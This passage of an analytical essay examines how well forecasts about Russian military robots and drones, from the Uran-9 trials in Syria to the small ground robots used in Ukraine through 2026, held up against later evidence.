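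Anisimov did not want the army to give up on the robots. He proposed one-time use against fixed, well-defended positions, with repair crews nearby. He said the robots should always accompany troops, so that a breakdown would not ruin the mission. Bendett compared this to a kamikaze role. For the longer term, Anisimov wanted secure communications, better optics, and navigation that would still work if satellite signals were lost.

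The forecast is an expert's judgement about how fast several technologies would improve. The trial supports his view of their state at the time, but a count of gun stoppages in Syria cannot show whether the problems would take five years or fifteen to fix.

### The industry's and the ministry's replies

In September 2018 an unnamed industry source told Jane's, the defence publisher, that the Uran-9 had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment". C4Defence's *Russia's Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018) and Asymmetric Dialogue's *Russia upgrades Uran-9 combat UGV* (2018) both quote the remark. The source also said engineers were working on the robot's range, response time and data bandwidth. Anisimov had complained of a short range, delayed firing and poor pictures, so the upgrade plan supports his account better than it supports the claim of high performance.

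The source also expected the trials to finish by the end of 2018. In early 2019, Task & Purpose reported that the army was adopting the robot. But state trials were still under way in December 2020, according to The National Interest's *Could Russia's Military Soon Have "Terminator" Robots?* (2020).

The army also had no settled idea of how to use such machines. Defense One's *Russia's Military Is Writing an Armed-Robot Playbook* (2019) reports that the MOD asked manufacturers to propose tactics for robots in urban and coastal combat. RIA Novosti attributed the request to the "virtual absence of a unified concept" for their use. The Combined Arms Academy was to review the proposals.

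According to Edmonds and Bendett, the MOD later claimed that it had taken the faults into account in a modernised version, and it began buying the robot in 2021. It also announced a unit of 20 Uran-9s that would study their use over several years. In September 2021 the robots did reconnaissance and provided fire support at the Zapad-2021 exercise. Edmonds and Bendett cite a news article in which General Oleg Salyukov, commander of the Ground Forces, called their use there successful.

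These steps show that the MOD still wanted the robot, but not that the engineers had fixed it. Neither Edmonds and Bendett nor Bendett's chapter for Chatham House gives a new control range, a count of stoppages, or any sign that the cannon could now fire on the move. The chapter's table puts the operator up to 4 km from the Uran-9, farther than originally claimed, even though the text describes the failures in Syria. Readers could easily mistake that figure for a measurement.

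The MOD was still buying robots to find out whether it needed them. Salyukov said on 1 October 2021 that the Ground Forces would accept both the Uran-9 and Nerekhta into service during 2022 and put them through "experimental military service". Cranny-Evans (2021) reported for Janes that the results would help decide how many robots to buy.

### Why the mine-clearing robots did better

Russian engineers had a much better experience in Syria with three unarmed robots, the Uran-6, Scarab and Sphera. The Uran-6 sets off or removes mines with attachments such as a flail, which beats the ground in front of the robot. Scarab is a small tracked vehicle with ordinary and thermal cameras, and Sphera is a wireless device that picks up images and sound from all directions. Both let the engineers inspect a place before anyone enters it.

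Edmonds and Bendett report that the engineering forces rated all three highly and that the MOD was starting to acquire them. They give no clearance rates, so the rating is only the users' opinion. But the users had operated the machines repeatedly, and Russian media had often shown the Uran-6 at work, whereas there was silence about the Uran-9.

The difference has a lot to do with the job. The sappers used the robots in areas that Syrian forces had already recaptured, so operators could stand fairly close and watch them. The Uran-6 has a control range of up to 1,500 m, according to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019), but rarely needs all of it. A mine does not move or shoot back. If the radio link drops for a minute, the robot can stop and the sappers can wait, whereas an armed robot that stops in a street may lose the fight. A mine-clearing robot can also work slowly, and does not have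 to hit a moving target or tell a soldier from a civilian.

Another reason, according to StrategyPage, is that many armies had used similar machines before. The Uran-6 was a version of a Croatian design, while the makers of the Uran-9 had to combine a new vehicle, a remote-controlled turret and a long-range radio link. So the success of the Uran-6 is good evidence that Russia could use remote-controlled machines in a war zone, but very little evidence about whether it could fight with them.

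### What was known about Nerekhta

The sources that CNA and Bendett used include no paper on Nerekhta comparable to Anisimov's. When Bendett discussed the Uran-9's failures in June 2018, he listed Nerekhta among the robots still being evaluated on "well-managed testing ranges" and warned its developers that they might meet the same problems outside those ranges.

The Russian articles used in Thomas's study describe Nerekhta's weapons and versions but do not report how well it worked. According to one from 2019, only a human operator working by remote control could decide to open fire. This fits badly with the robot's reputation as a platform for AI research, though the Advanced Research Foundation may well have tested other autonomous functions on it.

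According to Chatham House, Nerekhtas scouted and gave fire support within combined-arms units at Zapad-2021. This is the best evidence that the robot had been used for more than display. It shows that soldiers could drive and fire it in a planned exercise, but not how far its radio link reached or how often it broke down. Almost four years after officials said the army would start acquiring Nerekhta, Salyukov was still promising to accept it the following year.

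Nerekhta's record before 2022 looks cleaner because of a lack of published tests, so it would be wrong to call the robot either a success or a failure in that period.

### How Bendett changed his assessment

Anisimov's paper changed the tone of Bendett's writing. In January 2018, Bendett had warned of an American disadvantage. In June, he wrote that manufacturers sometimes talk up their products before there is proof that they work, and that the Uran-9 was "still a test bed". He ended the June article with nearly the opposite of the January headline, arguing that nobody should be surprised to meet Russian robots in a future war because the Russians had been so public about them.

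By April 2021 Bendett was describing a shared problem rather than a Russian lead. Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's Robot Army*, based on an interview with him, compares Russia's difficulties with those of the United States and notes that Putin had a much smaller budget. Bendett said that Russians routinely described the Uran-9 as able to drive itself to a target and destroy it, but that all public data on its tests "still shows a human operator directing the vehicle". The article adds that Syria had shown the robot to be lightly armoured and a burden to supply, but rejects the idea that Russia was building useless robots for propaganda.

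A month later Shoigu announced mass production of robots with AI that could fight autonomously. He did not say which robots he meant, so Russian experts had to guess.

Bendett still saw the robots as testbeds, as he had from the start, and still thought Russia was serious about them. But he no longer suggested that a large number of projects put Russia ahead. His later work also dealt more with what the robots were for. His Chatham House chapter cites Russian analysts who thought heavy artillery would annihilate machines like the Uran-9 in a battle between armoured forces, and who wanted to keep them for reconnaissance or low-intensity conflicts.

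In October 2021 Bendett told Cranny-Evans that the MOD was discussing the Uran-9 as a fully expendable weapon. Because the robot was expensive, the ministry would have to find a job in which it could afford to lose one. He thought the military's use of ground robots might change as it experimented with machines from small, less expensive ones like Nerekhta to large ones like the Uran-9, before it settled on which to use in combat.

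## How well did the research hold up after the invasion of Ukraine?

In their February 2022 paper, published three weeks before the invasion, CNA analysts Edmonds and Bendett wrote that drones were likely to play a large role in a war with Ukraine, above all in finding targets for artillery and missiles. They expected little from Russia's ground robots, which were less advanced, or from its naval ones. An appendix listed 18 systems that Russia might use.

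According to the evidence in Edmonds and Bendett's *Russia's Use of Uncrewed Systems in Ukraine* (2023), the broad forecast was right for the first year of the war. Russian forces constantly used drones to scout and direct artillery. The only ground robots the analysts could confirm were unarmed machines for clearing mines and inspecting buildings. At sea, they found one possible case, a video that supposedly showed a Russian unmanned boat hitting a bridge in February 2023.

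The evidence was also better than before the war. Both armies posted footage from the front, and the CNA team could check where and when a clip was filmed instead of relying on announcements.

### Seventeen seen, fourteen not

An appendix to the 2023 report contains a table titled "Matrix of Expected versus Seen Systems". It lists 31 systems, of which 17 had appeared in Ukraine and 14 had not. CNA had never forecast most of the 14, so the title is misleading, and the 55 per cent that appeared is not a success rate for CNA's forecasts.

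All 14 come from the table of AI-related systems that Edmonds and colleagues published in 2021, which listed any system mentioned in connection with AI or autonomy. They appear in the same order, with only an unnamed helicopter left out. They include Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo for attacking coasts; the humanoid robot Fedor; Vityaz, which had dived to the bottom of the Mariana Trench; and two unnamed drones. Nobody had reason to expect these in Ukraine, so their absence doesn't count against the forecast.

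The February 2022 list is a fairer test. It contained only one of the 14 missing systems, Galtel, an underwater robot that Russia had used off Syria.

| Type | Listed in February 2022 | Seen by March 2023 | Not seen | No entry in the 2023 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 (Leer-3) |
| Ground robots | 4 | 2 (Uran-6, Scarab) | 0 | 2 (Uran-14, Sphera) |
| Naval robots | 3 | 0 | 1 (Galtel) | 2 (Marlin-350, Diamant) |

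The text of the 2023 report mentions a few sightings of the Leer-3, which brings the total to 13 out of 18. That is a good result, but the predictions were easy to get right. Ten of the 11 drones had already served in Donbas or Syria, so the analysts were mostly predicting that Russia would bring equipment it already used. They had also written only that Russia "could" use these systems, so a system's absence from Ukraine doesn't prove them wrong.

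Five systems that the list had left out appeared in Ukraine. The most important was the Orlan-30, a drone with a laser that guides Krasnopol artillery shells to a target. Observers could identify Krasnopol strikes in footage from as early as March 2022, and Russian journalists later published videos of such strikes on American-made M777 howitzers.

### Okhotnik and Marker

In 2021 a Russian official promised that the armed forces would begin receiving the Okhotnik heavy combat drone in 2024. Edmonds and Bendett reported in March 2023 that it still existed as a single model in state testing and was highly unlikely to reach Ukraine soon. One did appear over Ukraine in October 2024. A Russian fighter shot it down, apparently because its operators had lost control of it, and it crashed near Kostiantynivka in the Donetsk region.

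In February 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, announced that several of the Advanced Research Foundation's Marker test vehicles had arrived in Donbas. He promised to test them with a tethered observation drone and, in a separate trial, with anti-tank weapons against Abrams and Leopard tanks. CNA's analysts advised readers to doubt him until they saw evidence, and listed Marker as absent in their table.

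They were right to be cautious. In *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, Bendett (2024) found no trace of the trials in Russian state media or in the Telegram channels that had advertised the robot's arrival. He thought any trial must have been secret and well controlled. He also found no sign of Udar, another armed robot among the 14.

### A poor measure of performance

CNA's table records whether each system was present in the war, which is a poor measure of how well it performed. Okhotnik's crash would change its entry from "No" to "Yes". The Orlan-10, which directed artillery throughout the first year, gets the same "Yes" as the secret Korsar drone, for which the report's only evidence is one that Ukraine shot down in November 2022. The Uran-6 also counts as present, although Edmonds and Bendett wrote that Russia used it sparingly and in what looked like "carefully orchestrated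 videos".

The forecasters also compiled the table from their own database and chose its entries. They left out the Uran-9 and Nerekhta, the robots that had attracted the most attention before the war, although the report's text discusses both as unseen. The table has no entry for the Chinese quadcopters or Iranian attack drones that Russia used in large numbers. Beside the table, they wrote, "We find, in general, few surprises in the types of platforms." But in the report's introduction, they called the prominence of commercial and foreign drones "unexpected".

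### What the earlier work missed

In the rest of the 2023 report, Edmonds and Bendett are far more critical of their own work. They had expected hundreds of armed Orlan-10s to give Russia a ground-attack capability, but they found no evidence of it. Russian media had shown the armed version only a few times, between May and July 2022, and Russia had lost many of the aircraft.

Russia probably had no more than several dozen Forpost-R and Orion combat drones at the start of the invasion. These had worked well against Syrian rebels, who had little air defence. They were vulnerable over Ukraine, and after some early attacks Russia seems to have reserved them for reconnaissance.

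The losses affected the whole fleet. By December 2022 the reconnaissance drones appeared "significantly depleted", and soldiers who had faced Ukraine's September counteroffensive near Kharkiv said they lacked drones and ammunition. Others told regional newspapers they were like "blind kittens". The February paper had described a fleet of more than 2,000 drones without discussing how long it would last against an army that could shoot back.

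Russian artillery could work with drones, as CNA had expected, but slowly. Edmonds and Bendett judged that the delay between finding a target and firing made it hard to hit anything mobile. They give no times, so it is unclear how far practice fell short of the near-real-time strikes Russian generals had described. One explanation, from a Russian Telegram channel, is that Russian units kept quadcopter pictures at battalion level or below, while Ukrainian units sent live video to higher commanders.

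The biggest omission was the commercial quadcopter. Despite the MOD's announced mass purchases, the analysts saw little evidence of these drones at the start of the invasion. Volunteers filled the gap by raising money on Telegram for Mavics, small camera drones made by the Chinese company DJI. Some volunteers claimed that a third of the quadcopters sent since March 2022 were lost on their first or second mission because the operators lacked skill.

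Those volunteers were asking for donations, so they had a motive to exaggerate the shortage. The best single piece of evidence that the shortage was real is the MOD's admission in September 2022 that most Russian-made drones did not meet its requirements, because the MOD had a motive to understate the problem.

The February paper did not discuss foreign suppliers, but Russia also turned to Iran for long-range attack drones. The Shahed-136, a loitering munition that Russia calls the Geran-2, reportedly cost about $20,000 and could fly hundreds of kilometres. Russian forces used it against Ukrainian guns and armour, then against the electricity supply. Ukraine shot down up to three-quarters of the first batch, but by early 2023 the two countries were planning a factory in Russia for at least 6,000 drones.

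CNA was right about the Lancet. It was on the February list, and by late 2022 Russian forces were using it more often, especially against Ukrainian artillery. According to Russian claims, they had fired several hundred Lancets and KUBs by October, and 1,500 more Lancets had been ordered.

### Bendett's defence of the field

Many people concluded in the first weeks of the war that Western analysts had overrated the Russian military. Bendett (2022) replied that June in *To Robot or Not to Robot*, published on the American defence website War on the Rocks. He conceded that Russia's use of unmanned systems had at first been weak or "altogether lacking". But by summer its forces were using drones much as they had practised before the war, and he argued that analysts had understood Russia's commitment to robotics all along.

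Russia's defence ministry was committed to unmanned systems, but this only partly defends Bendett's article, which was too generous about the capability its critics were questioning. He wrote of a "growing use of unmanned ground systems", citing the Uran-6 and a small reconnaissance robot called Kobra. He also argued that drones were meant to be expendable, so losing them was part of the plan. The depleted fleet of that December suggests that Russia had not planned for nearly enough losses.

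Bendett suggested that the early failures occurred because Russia had prepared its drone crews for an enemy like the one in Syria and underestimated Ukraine's air defences. American forces train against "red teams", which play the enemy and try to win. In Russian accounts of exercises, the drones always found the opponents, who were often just "saboteurs" and rarely used countermeasures. Even Zapad-2021, which included advanced defences against drones, probably followed a script.

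This fits what happened to the Forpost and the Orion, but the evidence is thin because Bendett relied on Russian media reports about the exercises. The MOD probably would not have publicised a drill in which its drones lost, so tougher training may have gone unreported. Scripted exercises also can't explain why Russia had so few combat drones and quadcopters, a shortage that came from purchasing and production. Edmonds and Bendett later explained the slow start differently, saying that Russia's leaders expected Kyiv to fall quickly and probably thought they would not need many drones.

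If Bendett was right about the exercises, his explanation also counts against CNA's forecast. The February paper had used Zapad-2021 as its evidence for the armed Orlan-10 and Forpost, but a reader could have noticed from public descriptions at the time that nobody was fighting back in that exercise. Bendett had made this point about ground robots in 2018, but he and Edmonds did not apply the same caution to drones until after the war began.

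### RAND's assessment

RAND, an American research organisation separate from CNA, provides a useful check. In *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, Marcinek and Han (2023) asked whether Russia could carry out its plans to robotise its armed forces. They began the study before the invasion, according to Re: Russia (2023), but published it in March 2023, so they too could use evidence from the first year of the war.

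Marcinek and Han found that Russian strategists wanted cheap robots that would make expensive American weapons uneconomical and would replace soldiers, whereas other armies might use robots only to support theirs. Russia was far from having such a force and lagged behind the United States, Israel and China. Marcinek and Han expected sanctions to make matters worse and thought Russia would need an innovation system that drew on private companies.

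RAND's conclusion supports CNA's view that Russia was serious about robots, and is blunter about how far behind Russia was. RAND also identified the route that Russia's ground-robot industry would take. By 2026 it had moved from state arms plants to private firms and public-private partnerships, according to StateWatch, an anti-corruption research group in Kyiv. The industry depended on Chinese parts, which fits RAND's expectation that Russia would look to China and to covert supply chains. One manufacturer's imports included shipments labelled "quadcopter spare parts".

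### The pre-war robots stayed away

Neither the Uran-9 nor the Nerekhta is known to have fought in Ukraine. By mid-2024, Bendett had found no deployment of either, or of the armed robots Soratnik and Shturm. The only exception among the pre-war combat robots was a single Platforma-M that appeared in occupied territory in May 2023, probably for a test.

Two years later StateWatch reached the same conclusion. According to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*, StateWatch found that the Uran-9 had not appeared at the front. Levytska (2026) reports in *Russia uses at least 20 types of ground robotic systems* that StateWatch judged the Uran-9, Nerekhta, Marker and Platforma-M to have remained largely demonstration systems. StateWatch campaigns for sanctions on the makers of Russian robots, so it has no reason to play down the threat. With so many drones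 filming the front, the ten-ton Uran-9 could hardly have fought there for long unnoticed.

Bendett gives several reasons. Russia had built very few of the robots, often just one prototype, and had tested them where nobody was trying to destroy them. The MOD had no clear plan for protecting them in battle or recovering them afterwards. Then the front filled with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small and steered into a target by a pilot watching through a video link. These drones made a zone 10 to 15 km deep deadly for any large vehicle.

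The reports from Zapad-2021 look even less reliable in hindsight. The Russian news agency TASS reported that the Uran-9 had "destroyed enemy units at a distance of 3-5 km", well beyond the 2 km range of its sights in Syria.

### Cheap robots at the front

The robots that reached the front are small, simple and mostly unarmed. The most common is the Kuryer, a tracked vehicle that began as a volunteer project and can carry up to 200 kg. Its basic version cost around a million roubles ($11,000) in 2024, a sixth of the reported price of a Platforma-M. In May 2024 an officer asked Putin whether Russia could mass-produce it, and Putin agreed.

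Defence Blog lists three models in serial production by April 2026: the Kuryer, the Varan and the Impulse-M. StateWatch also counts the Omich among the most widespread. It identified 32 Russian models, at least 20 of which had been used in combat.

The number of robots Russia has is much less certain. StateWatch estimated production at hundreds a year. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said the army had received several hundred in 2024 and would get ten times as many in 2025. Ukraine claimed to have hit more than 4,000 during 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*), yet its General Staff counted only 3,213 for the entire war as of 23 November.

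The two Ukrainian figures can't both be counts of destroyed robots. The larger one may include damaged robots or count the same robot more than once. Even the smaller one is hard to reconcile with production in the hundreds, unless output rose sharply in 2026 or StateWatch missed many robots that troops built themselves. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* reports that the General Staff's list started at 1,306 earlier in the year, so the number in use was probably growing fast.

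Most of the ground robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, or lay and clear mines. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) describes the technology as still at an early stage, in Russia and elsewhere, and finds it most common in Russian engineering units. StateWatch estimates that robots handle only about 0.2 per cent of Russian military logistics. It says they bring about 90 per cent of supplies to the Pokrovsk sector on the Ukrainian side.

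Evidence of Russian robots in combat is weaker. A Russian soldier described an attack in spring 2024 in which several Kuryers surprised Ukrainian troops with machine-gun fire and caused casualties. Video from 29 March, possibly of the same attack, shows Ukrainian FPV drones destroying the robots. Later, a Russian airborne brigade supposedly attacked in the Zaporizhzhia region using only robots. Bendett told Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs, that no footage of that assault was public.

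Russian manufacturers and soldiers continue to add weapons to ground robots. Fiorenza's *Russia shows more applications of Kuryer UGV* describes videos from April 2026 of one Kuryer with an automatic mortar and another firing a North Korean rocket launcher. The videos show that both weapons can be mounted on the robot and that the launcher can be fired from it, but neither video is evidence of a hit on an enemy position.

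### Anisimov's forecast after eight years

Anisimov's 2018 forecast covered the next 10 to 15 years, so it runs until at least 2028. Whether it is holding depends on what counts as taking part effectively in combat.

He has been right so far about heavy robots that fight like tanks. Several of the faults he listed persist in the new machines. Internal Russian documents reviewed by StateWatch list poor thermal cameras as a problem, and electronic warfare easily suppresses ordinary radio links. Developers have tried to get round the jamming with fibre-optic cable and other methods, and the documents describe control through Starlink satellites as stable. However, the robots still depend on a link to a remote operator.

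Anisimov was too pessimistic if he meant ground robots of every kind. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most of these missions are for supply and evacuation, but they take place under fire and units depend on them. Public footage also shows Ukrainian assaults carried out by robots alone.

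His advice to use robots once, against fixed positions, has held up better than the dates he predicted. Small Russian machines such as the Lyagushka and the Skorpion now do roughly that by driving explosives into Ukrainian dugouts. An $11,000 robot is worth sending even if it won't survive the mission, which was never true of the Uran-9.

Drones also threaten armed robots on a scale that did not exist when he wrote. In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, but Russian drones stopped the attack (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).
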